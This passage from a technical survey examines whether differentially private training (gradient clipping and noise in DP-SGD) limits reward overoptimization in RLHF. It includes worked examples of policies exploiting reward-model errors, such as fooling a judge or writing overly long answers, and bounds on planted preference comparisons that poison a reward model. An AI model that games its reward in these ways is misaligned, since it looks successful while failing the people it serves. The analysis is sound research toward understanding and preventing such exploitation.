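3. The final policy is in U exactly when the reward model is in S. Changing one comparison changes the probability of S by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, so the same holds for U.
4. This is true for every random seed, so it is also true when the seed is random.

The argument does not depend on the number of steps or the size of λ, so a policy whose training stopped at the peak of true reward has the same ε as one trained for a hundred times as long.

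A policy can satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee, and still be extremely overoptimized. This happened in the maths experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, where the policy learned to fool the judge without using any private records, because the judge was a fixed model and the problems were public.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, rely on post-processing. They train only the reward model privately and then derive the policy from it, either by reweighting the reference policy's responses or by best-of-n sampling. This lets them use all of the comparisons and the whole privacy budget for the reward model. A developer who wants privacy for the comparisons therefore doesn't need to clip or add noise in the policy stage, where doing so might limit overoptimization.

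If the prompts are private, as in the work of Wu, Inan and colleagues, the policy stage needs its own protection. DP-SGD then acts on the policy itself, but the guarantee still concerns single prompts. It doesn't rule out a trick that earns a high score on every prompt, because such a trick doesn't depend on any one of them. A given ε also doesn't fix the length of the run. In the formula of Abadi and colleagues, doubling the number of prompts at the same batch size halves the sampling rate q, which allows four times as many steps at the same σ and ε.

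If DP-SGD does limit overoptimization, the reason must lie in what its clipping and noise do to the updates.

### When a few records cause the error

The case for privacy is much stronger if the reward error comes from a few bad records, because a private reward model limits their effect. For example, somebody might plant comparisons that favour a particular product, or a careless rater might mislabel several answers on an unusual topic.

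The guarantee for one record extends to k records by taking them one at a time. Each addition or removal multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and adds δ. After k changes,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy. Suppose that, without any planted records, the chance of ending up with a reward model that favours the product is 0.1%. With δ = 0, the guarantee limits that chance to the following values:

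| ε | 1 planted record | 5 records | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 15% | no limit |
| 1 | 0.27% | 15% | no limit | no limit |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Setting δ to 10⁻⁵ adds about 0.2 percentage points to the entry for ten records at ε = 0.5. Changing the label on an existing record counts as two changes, so the same level of protection covers half as many mislabelled records as added or removed ones.

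*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) states the same limit from the attacker's side. Each possible model gets a score for how far it is from what the attacker wants. When δ = 0, altering k records can reduce the expected score by at most a factor of e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the attacker has to alter at least seven records to halve the expected score and at least 47 to cut it a hundredfold. Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two simpler kinds of private training, which worked once the attacker controlled enough records. These attacks achieved less than the theorem allows, so real protection may be better than the table suggests, or stronger attacks may exist.

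In a preference dataset of realistic size, such as 300,000 comparisons, 300 planted records are only 0.1% of the data, but they make the factor e^(kε) about ten trillion even at ε = 0.1. Privacy can therefore offer a proven defence against a handful of bad records when ε is well below 8, but not against a pattern that runs through hundreds of them.

Differential privacy limits the influence of rare corrections as much as that of rare attacks. If only five comparisons in the dataset involve a confident answer with a dangerous drug dose, and the raters correctly rejected it each time, a private reward model still can't respond strongly to those five records. This could leave the policy with one more error to exploit.

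### What privacy costs the reward model

Cho and Sun work out how much a private reward model costs the policy. They measure the policy by its penalized true reward, which is the true reward minus λ times the KL divergence, and compare it with the best possible policy by that measure. With n comparisons and a reward model that has d adjustable parameters, the shortfall is at most about

(1/λ) [d/n + d/(n²ε²)],

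leaving out constants and logarithms.

The d/n term is ordinary sampling error and would be there without privacy. Each parameter is off by about 1/√n, and summing the squared errors over d parameters gives d/n. The other term is the error that privacy adds. One record shifts the average gradient by about 1/n, so hiding that shift takes noise of about 1/(nε) in each of d directions, and the squares add up to d/(n²ε²).

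The factor 1/λ reflects how strongly the policy is optimized. The ideal penalized policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/λ), up to a constant. If the reward model's score for a response is off by u, the response's probability is off by a factor of roughly exp(u/λ). For small errors, the resulting loss of penalized true reward works out at

Var(u)/(2λ),

where the variance is over the policy's responses. Halving λ doubles the damage from the same errors. Privacy in the reward stage increases Var(u), so under this theory it makes strong optimization more harmful, which is the opposite of the hoped-for side benefit.

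The extra harm may be small, because the privacy term is larger than the sampling term only when the number of comparisons, n, is below about 1/ε². That threshold is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01, and most preference datasets are bigger. But the constants left out of the formula matter, since in Cho and Sun's simulations with 1,000 comparisons, relaxing ε from 1 to 2 still cut the shortfall by about half.

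No private algorithm can avoid the performance loss entirely. Cho and Sun prove a lower bound for all such algorithms that matches their formula, up to logarithmic factors, when n exceeds both d/ε and a multiple of d. The proof uses two situations that differ only in the best answer to one rare kind of prompt. The few comparisons that reveal this difference can change a private algorithm's output only slightly.

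This theory's assumptions rule out shared errors. It takes the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so the reward model can represent it exactly and the shortfall vanishes as n grows. It also assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between a response's probability under any policy and its probability under the reference policy. For a policy at 20 nats, the peak in the earlier illustration, that ratio must be at least e^20, or nearly 500 million, for some responses. The formula is therefore a guide to how much privacy adds to the shortfall near the reference policy, but it can't describe the region where overoptimization is worst.

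Another way to express the cost is as a loss of data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues, in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study a stricter arrangement that protects each label before the developer receives it. The shortfall there scales as

1 / [(e^ε − 1)² n].

Tightening ε from 0.69 to 0.27 makes this about ten times larger, which is equivalent to throwing away nine comparisons in ten.

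Under the √min(log M, K) law, the divergence that M comparisons can support grows with log M, so dividing M by 10 lowers it by log 10, or about 2.3 nats, whatever the initial M. As a rough estimate, a tenfold loss in the earlier example with 300,000 comparisons would reduce the useful divergence from 8.7 nats to 6.4, and the ceiling on true reward from 4.2 standard deviations to 3.6.

This is only a heuristic. Aouad and colleagues did not study privacy, and noise in a reward model's parameters may not act like missing data. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a developer could not use 2.3 nats as a correction in a real run. The more reliable conclusion is that a less accurate reward model calls for stopping earlier.

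### How a KL penalty can make answers private

A privacy guarantee does not limit optimization, but a KL penalty, which does, can also provide a form of privacy. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that answers sampled from a KL-penalized policy can be differentially private without added noise, because the sampling is already random.

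Their starting point is the ideal penalized policy for a prompt,

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that adding or removing one record shifts the reward of any response by at most Δ. The factor exp(r(y)/λ) then changes by at most a factor of e^(Δ/λ). Every term in Z changes by at most the same factor, so Z does too. In the worst case the numerator rises while Z falls, and the probability of the response changes by a factor of

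e^(Δ/λ) × e^(Δ/λ) = e^(2Δ/λ).

One sampled answer is therefore differentially private with ε = 2Δ/λ and δ = 0. With Δ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, ε is 0.02, and doubling λ halves ε to 0.01.

The guarantee covers a single answer. Privacy losses add up, so 100 answers cost up to 100 times as much, or ε = 2 in this example. It doesn't cover the policy's weights at all. Anybody who has the weights of both the policy and the reference policy can compute

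λ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))] = r(y) − r(y′),

and so read off the exact difference between the reward model's scores for any two responses, with no noise to protect the records behind them. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is a weaker notion of privacy than a private policy, which can answer any number of questions at no further cost.

Real training also only approximates the ideal policy. If the trained policy's log-probabilities are within 0.5 of the ideal ones, ε grows by up to 1. Δ may not be small either. For preference data, Zhang and colleagues bound ε for a single label by a constant times d/(nλ), where d is the number of reward model parameters and n is the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover every feature well. The constant is about 17 if the reward parameter vector has length at most 1 and coverage is at a plausible level. A reward model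 with 2,000 parameters, 30,000 comparisons and λ = 0.1 would then have ε ≈ 11 for each answer, which is a very weak guarantee.

Under this result, a private policy can still be far from its reference. Increasing λ lowers ε and restrains the policy, but reducing Δ lowers ε without restraining the policy. Suppose the developers collect so many comparisons that Δ falls to one millionth. They could then cut λ to 0.001, which leaves almost no penalty, and each answer would still have ε = 0.002. If the raters all preferred longer answers, the policy could then write extremely long ones.

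## How clipping changes the updates a policy learns from

Clipping changes how much each response counts in the policy's updates, and its effect is easiest to see with the noise set to zero.

### Which responses have the largest gradients

For a response y to a prompt x, the policy gradient is

g = A ∇log π(y|x),

where A is the advantage over the baseline. The other factor, called the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. The length of g is |A| times the length of the score function. A response can therefore have a large gradient because its reward was far from the baseline, because the policy thought it unlikely, or both.

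Cho and Sun point out that the score function equals ∇π/π, and that π can be arbitrarily close to zero, so nobody can name a limit on the score function's size that holds for every response. DPO has the same problem. But if developers train only the last layer of the reward model, on features of length at most L, the gradient for one comparison is never longer than 2L, so they can set the clipping threshold C to 2L and clipping will never change a gradient. Clipping is therefore likely to distort training most in the policy stage, where it might also limit overoptimization.

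For a language model, rarity matters less than the formula ∇π/π suggests. The model picks each token with a softmax, which turns a score for every token in the vocabulary into a probability, and when π is tiny, ∇π usually is too. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that if each layer's sensitivity to its input stays within fixed limits, a token's gradient, measured at any layer's activations, lies between two constants times |A|(1 − π). A token with probability 1% has a gradient roughly 100 times as large as one with probability 99%, but making the token even rarer adds almost nothing to its gradient. In their experiments on logic puzzles, the gradients of the model's parameters followed roughly the same pattern, and updating only the tokens with probability below 25% changed the policy in nearly the same way as updating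 all of them.

Extreme advantages can make gradients larger still. Yang and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It computes A by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, each success has an advantage of

√((1 − p)/p),

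where p is the share of successes in the group. The advantage is 1 when half the responses succeed and about 10 when one in a hundred does.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate a trivial reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based world. Success earned 10 points, and a small bonus for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed almost only in the bonus, and the division turned these small differences into advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. Making the bonus ten times smaller changed nothing, because its standard deviation shrank by the same factor. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the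 bonus.

Outliers may also become more common as training goes on. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) found that PPO's gradients developed heavier tails during training on simulated control tasks, as the policy moved further from the one that had generated the data.

### A batch in which clipping defeats an exploit

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to concise answers among ordinary ones but greatly overrates extremely long ones. In one batch, 1% of the responses are extremely long, and each has a gradient of norm 10 that pushes the policy towards longer responses. The other 99% have gradients with norms between 0.05 and 1. These mostly cancel out, leaving an average gradient of norm 0.05 that pushes the policy towards concision.

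Without clipping, the exploit pulls with a strength of 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 against 0.05, and the policy learns to write longer answers. Clipping at C = 1 cuts the exploit's pull to 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and leaves the other responses alone. Now the policy learns to be concise. The result depends on how common the exploit is:

| Share of responses with the exploit | Exploit's pull, unclipped | Exploit's pull, clipped at 1 | Pull of the other responses |
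|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 4.8% | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

With clipping, the exploit dominates the update once its share f satisfies f > 0.05(1 − f), which happens at about 4.8%. This threshold is roughly ten times higher than the one without clipping, which is about 0.5%. The increase could matter a great deal when an exploit first appears, but it doesn't stop one that is already common.

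The example relies on three conditions that may not hold in real training.

Clipping can reverse the direction of learning only when something else in the batch, such as the preference for concision among ordinary answers, competes with the exploit for the same parameters. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, an exploit with probability p and an honest answer, and the exploit earns 10 points more. The policy's single parameter θ is the log-odds of the exploit. An exploit sample has an advantage of 10(1 − p) and a score of 1 − p, so it pushes θ up by 10(1 − p)². An honest sample has an advantage of −10p and a score of −p, so it also pushes θ up, by 10p². Clipping shortens these pushes but can't change their sign. At p = 1%, it makes the exploit's growth about nine times slower, but the exploit still takes over eventually. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO in a similar way and compares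 it to natural selection, because the kind of answer with the higher average advantage keeps gaining share.

The threshold also has to separate the exploit's gradients from the ordinary ones. If the ordinary gradients had length 5, clipping at 1 would weaken their pull about fivefold, to 0.01, the same as the exploit's. Private training often shortens ordinary gradients too. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that clipping shortened every gradient at every step in one set of private GPT-2 runs, and 20% to 60% of gradients in several text-classification tasks. When clipping shortens every gradient, each response's gradient ends up with the same length C. The update then keeps the sign of each response's advantage but loses its size, so a response that barely beats the baseline counts as much as one that beats it by a wide margin. This removes the exploit's extra weight,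 but also the information about which good answers were best.

Finally, the exploit has to be rare among the records that training clips. A record in the policy stage may be a prompt with all the responses sampled for it. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a private version of GRPO that uses such records and clips the combined gradient of each prompt's group. Suppose each group has 100 responses, one of which contains the exploit, and the group's average gradient has a pull of 0.10 towards the exploit and 0.05 against it. The total is far shorter than 1, so clipping at C = 1 leaves it unchanged, and every group's gradient still favours the exploit. Lowering C wouldn't help, because it would shrink both pulls by the same factor. Group clipping can therefore limit only the exploits that appear in responses to a few of the prompts.

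### Rare good responses lose too

The arithmetic above would be the same if the long answers were good. Suppose 1% of responses point out a false premise in the question, the reward model correctly gives them a very high score, and the updates from the other responses favour answering the question as asked. With the same numbers, ordinary training teaches the policy to question the premise, while clipped training teaches it not to.

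On hard problems, GRPO learns from rare successes by giving them large advantages. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, its advantage is about 10. Clipping weakens the resulting update just as it weakens an update that reinforces an exploit. The policy may still learn the successful behavior if other updates don't counteract it, but more slowly.

Experiments disagree on how useful large gradients are. Yang and colleagues gave less weight to improbable tokens and, in a separate method, updated them apart from the probable ones. Together the two changes improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results on logic puzzles by 46%. They argue that improbable tokens have large gradients that drown out the rest. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 75% became more probable, as they should have. *GMTS* (2026) instead uses gradient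 size to choose which tokens to train on, and also reports better reasoning. Both papers adjust training by token, while private training clips whole records. Both also study reasoning problems, where rewards are usually more reliable than those from a learned reward model. Their results are therefore evidence about how efficiently a policy learns, but provide little evidence about whether it exploits errors in the reward.

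### A speed limit that Adam largely removes

Clipping also limits how fast the policy can move. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so the average of B of them can't be longer than C either, and one step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters by at most ηC. By the triangle inequality, T steps without noise move them by at most

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ ηCT.

With η = 0.001, C = 1 and T = 2,000, the parameters can move a distance of at most 2. (DP-SGD draws batches of random size but always divides by B, so an unusually large batch can exceed the limit slightly.)

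For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the distance moved, so it can grow at most in proportion to T. This limits how fast the policy moves, but a long enough run can still reach a distant optimum. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) notes that reaching an optimum at distance R takes at least R/(ηC) steps. Halving the learning rate halves the speed limit, just as halving C does. The paper also shows that when every step uses the full gradient over all the data, clipping changes only the gradient's length, so training still approaches a point where the gradient is zero but takes longer. A speed limit can therefore support claim 1 (slower optimization) and perhaps claim 2 (stopping nearer the peak), but not claim 3 (a better frontier).

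In plain gradient descent, the clipping threshold C can act much like a second learning rate. When clipping shortens every gradient, doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η. Training can be sensitive to this choice. Bu and colleagues report that an image classifier trained with DP-SGD reached 45% accuracy at the best threshold, 31% at twice that threshold and 0.1% at four times.

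Most language models, however, are trained with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, u, and moves the parameter by about ηm/√u. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, so do m and √u, and the step stays the same. Bu and colleagues prove that the clipping threshold C cancels out of Adam and several similar optimizers if clipping gives every gradient the same length. In private GPT-2 runs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, results were almost identical across the smaller thresholds.

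A small C doesn't ensure a small step under Adam, because Adam's limit on each step, roughly η per parameter, doesn't depend on C. With a billion parameters and η = 10⁻⁶, one step can have a length of about 0.03. Plain gradient descent with the same η and C = 1 could move only 0.000001, though in practice the two optimizers use very different learning rates.

Adam still keeps the relative weights that clipping sets, because clipping comes first. In the batch with the long answers, the net pull is 0.05 towards length without clipping and 0.04 towards concision with it. Adam rescales either one into a step of about the usual size. So under Adam, clipping does little to shrink the policy's steps but can still change their direction. This counts against claim 1 and leaves claim 3 open.

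### A bias that smaller steps don't remove

Averaging over more examples reduces the random error in an ordinary gradient, but it does not remove the distortion from per-example clipping. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example. A model has one parameter x and three training examples, with losses ½(x + 3)², ½(x + 3)² and ½(x − 9)². The average loss is lowest at x = 1, where the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. Clipping at 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so training moves x downwards. It settles at x = −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which sum to zero.

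Clipping moves the answer most of the way from the mean of the three examples to their median. This helps if the example at 9 is a mistake and hurts if it is the only correct one.

In another of their counterexamples, the two examples have their optima at −3 and 3. With C = 1, the clipped gradients cancel at every x between −2 and 2, so training can stop anywhere in that range. A policy stuck in such a region would stop gaining proxy reward, but its true reward could be high or low.

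Chen and colleagues also prove that if the gradients scatter symmetrically around their average, the expected clipped gradient never points against the unclipped one, and clipping mostly slows training. When they trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradients were lopsided at the start and became more symmetric during training. This is reassuring for private training in general, where people want to reach the optimum of the training objective. It is less helpful for limiting overoptimization, because the objective is the proxy reward, and a policy that still reaches its optimum can exploit all the reward's errors. Symmetry also seems unlikely when a rare response has an advantage of 10 and all the others have advantages slightly below zero.

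Koloskova and colleagues measure how large the bias can get. Write v for the standard deviation of single-example gradients around their average. For any C, there are smooth problems on which clipped training comes to rest only where the full gradient still has a length of around

min(v, v²/C),

up to a constant factor. They also prove that the bias never needs to be much worse than this. Their proof uses a problem much like the exploit batch. With v = 1, about 6.7% of the examples have their optimum at −4 and the rest have theirs at 0, so the average loss is lowest at −0.27. With C = 1, training settles at −0.07, much closer to what the majority wants. Smaller steps don't help, and neither do larger batches.

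Raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) points out that the known method for exact convergence needs a threshold that grows with the number of steps, which conflicts with privacy. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) shows that the bias also remains when the threshold is chosen from the data as a fixed percentile of the gradient lengths. An example in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) fits rare exploits especially well. Suppose 1% of the examples have their optimum at −100 and the rest have theirs at 0, so the average loss is lowest at −1. If training starts above 0 and clips at the 99th percentile, it settles at exactly 0, where it would settle without the 1%.

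These are worst cases, so they don't show that every clipped run has a large bias. But clipping often stays active to the end of training. Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, found that clipping still shortened a significant fraction of gradients when their best-tuned runs had converged. They add that the bias can be hard to detect in private settings, where nobody may be allowed to see the unclipped gradients.

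### Whether the bias favours the true reward

Clipping uses no information about the true reward beyond what the reward model supplies, so it helps only if the model's errors produce larger and rarer gradients than its correct judgements do.

Some reward model errors probably produce large gradients, at least at first. A strange string of symbols that happens to fool the reward model is improbable and has a high advantage, so clipping would greatly shrink its gradient. If the gradients from other responses also opposed it, clipping might keep the policy from producing the string more often.

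Some errors don't produce gradients that stand out. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, the error affects every response. Clipping leaves the incentive to write longer responses in place, and may even strengthen it relative to the incentive from a rare response that earns a high score for a good reason. Even when an error produces large advantages, clipping may not stop it. Wang's prediction bonus produced large advantages in every group of failed attempts, where little counteracted it, so clipping would probably have slowed the collapse without preventing it.

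Clipping could also speed up overoptimization. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) uses clipping without privacy noise to estimate the average gradient when a few examples have extreme gradients. On an image-classification task, the method beat both ordinary training and whole-batch clipping, even allowing for the extra computing time. Its thresholds vary within the batch, so it differs somewhat from the clipping in DP-SGD. But if the extreme gradients in preference training are mostly due to chance, a similar effect would give the policy a less noisy estimate of how to raise the proxy reward. The policy might then reach and pass the peak in true reward in fewer steps.

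Work on clipping in language-model reinforcement learning has mostly concerned operations other than per-example clipping. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the usual practice is to clip the whole batch's gradient at about 1.0, and clipping in more than 20% of steps suggests that the learning rate is too high. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) measured how much of the gradient PPO's ratio clip removes and found that this amount tends to grow during training, as does the gradient itself. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ratio clip with a smooth penalty and found that the policy exploited verbosity less, so the ratio clip seems to restrain exploits less well than that penalty. Nobody appears to have varied per-example clipping on its own while measuring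 true reward.

The nearest direct comparison is from supervised fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, which can weaken its safety training, and measured how often attacks got it to comply with harmful requests. The lowest attack success rate with gradient clipping was 31.2%. Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients reduced it to 10.2%. Large gradients were a sign of examples that weakened safety in that setting, but clipping the gradients helped far less than removing the examples, because the model still learned from the clipped examples.

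## What added noise does to a policy

At every step, DP-SGD adds random noise to each of the policy's parameters, and this noise is unrelated to the reward. The noise has a mean of zero but doesn't cancel completely, so over a whole run it moves the policy some distance from where clipping alone would have taken it.

### How far noise moves the parameters

One step of plain gradient descent adds noise with standard deviation ησC/B to each parameter. The draws are independent, so their variances add up, and after T steps the standard deviation is ησC√T/B. Across P parameters, the total displacement has a length of about

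ησC√(TP)/B.

The learning signal accumulates faster. Write mC for the length of the average clipped gradient, where m lies between 0 and 1 and is small if the gradients of different responses mostly cancel. If this average always points the same way, it moves the parameters a distance of ηmCT. The ratio of the two distances is

noise/signal = σ√P / (Bm√T).

Suppose a policy has a million trainable parameters, with σ = 0.6, B = 1,024 and m = 0.01. In a single step, the noise moves the parameters 59 times as far as the signal does. The ratio falls to about 4 after 200 steps, and the two distances would be equal after about 3,400 steps. If the average gradient changes direction during training, the signal moves the parameters a shorter net distance and the ratio stays higher.

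Even at a ratio of 4, the noise doesn't drown out the signal, because it spreads over a million directions and its displacement along the signal's own direction is only about 0.4% of the signal's. The policy therefore learns nearly as much as it would without noise, but it also moves in many directions unrelated to the reward. Noise can hide a steady pull only if the pull is smaller than the random displacement in the same direction, which in this example means less than 0.4% of the update's strength. It may therefore hide a weak but correct lesson, but not an exploit strong enough to dominate the update.

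Doubling the batch size halves the ratio if σ stays the same, but it also uses each record more often, which costs privacy. In the formula of Abadi and colleagues, the required σ is proportional to q√T/ε, and q is B divided by the number of records N. Putting this into the ratio makes both B and T cancel, which leaves something proportional to

√(P log(1/δ)) / (Nεm).

According to this formula, only more data, fewer parameters, a looser guarantee or better-aligned gradients would help. But the formula breaks down when σ is small. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) explains that ε then rises exponentially as σ falls, so large batches are still the most effective way to reduce the noise in each update.

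Low-rank adaptation reduces P by freezing a weight matrix and training two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the frozen one. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, so √P falls by a factor of 16. Training all the weights of a billion-parameter policy would raise the ratio in the example from 4 to about 130. The comparison is rough because m may change too, and changing one adapter parameter may affect the outputs more than changing one ordinary weight.

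The √T growth also assumes that nothing pulls the parameters back. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) gives a formula for noise on a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature μ, each step multiplies the existing displacement by 1 − ημ, so old noise fades. With ημ = 0.01 and fresh noise at every step, the variance levels off at about what 50 steps would produce if nothing pulled the parameters back. In directions where the loss is flat, the noise keeps accumulating. This could harm a policy. If the reward model doesn't penalize factual errors, for example, nothing in the training objective opposes random changes that cause them.

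### How much divergence the noise adds

For a small parameter change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix introduced earlier. The expression ΔᵀFΔ is a sum of terms F_ij Δ_i Δ_j. If Δ is random with mean zero, the average of Δ_i Δ_j is the entry Σ_ij of its covariance matrix Σ. On average, noise therefore adds

½ tr(FΣ)

nats, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In plain DP-SGD, if nothing pulls the parameters back, this is

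½ (ησC/B)² T tr(F).

The signal adds a divergence of ½(ηmCT)²f, where f measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in the signal's direction. This divergence grows with T², while the noise's divergence grows with T. The ratio of the noise's divergence to the signal's is the square of the earlier ratio, multiplied by the average sensitivity over all directions and divided by f.

In the example, the squared ratio is about 17. If the signal's direction is no more sensitive than average, the noise adds 17 times as much divergence as the learning does. If that direction is 100 times as sensitive as average, the noise adds only 17% as much. The truth seems more likely to be closer to the second case, because policy gradients are combinations of score functions, which point in directions that change the outputs. The size of the effect in a particular run has to be measured.

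The approximation works well on real language models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of open models and compared the measured divergence with the formula's prediction. Between 0.001 and 0.05 nats per token, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 0.986. The formula was off by at most 15% below 0.25 nats per token, but above 2 nats per token the measured divergence was typically 40% higher than predicted. A divergence of 20 nats over a 300-token response is about 0.07 nats per token, so the formula should remain useful at the divergences where overoptimization matters. But Felicio added the noise to finished models all at once, whereas private training adds it gradually and the policy can adjust to it.

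Felicio's results also suggest how such noise affects text. At 0.01 nats per token, the model's most likely next token changed at roughly 1% to 6% of positions, depending on the model and the text.

A small random push is as likely to raise the reward as to lower it, so to first order this divergence adds no reward on average. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on reward that grows with the square root of the divergence. If noise accounts for 10 of a policy's 20 nats, the ceiling for the remaining 10 is about 29% lower than the ceiling for all 20. This counts against claim 3, at least when policies are compared at equal KL divergence.

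Reinforcement learning researchers have added noise to a policy's parameters to make agents try new behaviour. *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) warns that large perturbations can degrade performance because they produce a significantly different policy. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) notes that the scale of such noise is hard to interpret, so its method adjusts the scale according to how much the agent's actions change. DP-SGD instead sets its noise according to the privacy guarantee. Parameter noise that helps a policy discover new behaviour may also help it find new ways to exploit the reward.

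### Averaging over perturbations

The best argument for noise concerns the shape of the training objective. Let J(θ) be the proxy reward minus any penalty, and let z be a random vector with independent standard normal entries. Averaging J over perturbations of size s gives

E[J(θ + sz)] ≈ J(θ) + (s²/2) tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. The first-order term averages zero. At a peak the second derivatives are negative, so the extra term acts as a penalty, and a sharper peak pays a larger one.

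*The sharp, the flat and the shallow* (2019) writes the exact average as a convolution, which blurs the objective. The table gives the heights of two one-dimensional bell-shaped peaks after blurring. Before blurring, the sharp peak has height 3 and standard deviation 0.1, and the broad peak has height 2 and standard deviation 1.

| Size of perturbation, s | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
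| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.79 |

If the sharp peak is an exploit and the broad one is good behaviour, perturbations of 0.2 are enough to reverse their order.

Noisy gradient descent does some of this averaging automatically. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) presents the argument for the noise that comes from random batches. Let f be the loss, y the position just before the latest noise is added, and ηω the displacement the noise causes. The optimizer computes its next gradient at y − ηω instead of y. Averaged over the noise, that gradient is the gradient of a smoothed function, E[f(y − ηω)]. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian privacy noise.

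The smoothing is very slight, though, because its width is the noise from one step. With η = 0.001 and C = 1, the example gives ησC/B ≈ 0.0000006 per parameter. Noise accumulated over many steps is larger, but it moves the policy to one random point and doesn't average the reward over many points. Evolution strategies, covered in a later section, do test many perturbed copies at each step.

*An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent can avoid getting stuck in narrow, sharp minima. The theorem requires the gradients, averaged over a neighbourhood of each point, to point towards the desired solution. In ordinary machine learning, this helps the optimizer find a lower loss. For a policy, a lower loss means a higher penalized proxy reward, so escaping poor local optima could lead to more overoptimization. Smoothing from the noise would protect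 the true reward only if exploits tend to occupy sharper peaks than good behaviour does.

### Noise as a temperature

A further argument treats noise as a temperature. As the step size shrinks, noisy gradient descent approaches a continuous process called Langevin diffusion, which *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (2022) uses for private sampling. Under suitable conditions, this process settles into a fixed distribution over parameters, as *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021) explains. For a policy, the density would be proportional to

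exp(J(θ)/τ).

If clipping leaves the gradients unchanged, matching the noise in one step of DP-SGD to the noise in the diffusion gives a temperature of τ = ησ²C²/(2B²). A high temperature would spread the policy over many parameter settings, including ones with a mediocre proxy reward. The probability of ending up in a region would then depend on its volume as well as its proxy reward, so a broad peak could be more likely than a higher but narrower one.

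At the example's settings, with η = 0.001 and C = 1, the temperature τ is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Around a quadratic peak, the noise lowers the average reward by τ/2 per parameter, or less than 0.0001 points for a million parameters. If training settled at such a peak, the noise would do almost nothing to stop the policy from maximizing the proxy reward. The temperature rises in proportion to the learning rate. Clipping can also raise the effective temperature, because it weakens the pull back towards the peak without weakening the noise.

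Real runs are also unlikely to reach this equilibrium. The time needed to cross a dip of depth h between two peaks grows roughly as exp(h/τ), which is far too long at such a low temperature. If the reward has a lower limit and the parameters are unbounded, no equilibrium exists, because exp(J/τ) never falls below some positive value and its integral over the infinite parameter space is infinite. The policy would eventually drift away without limit.

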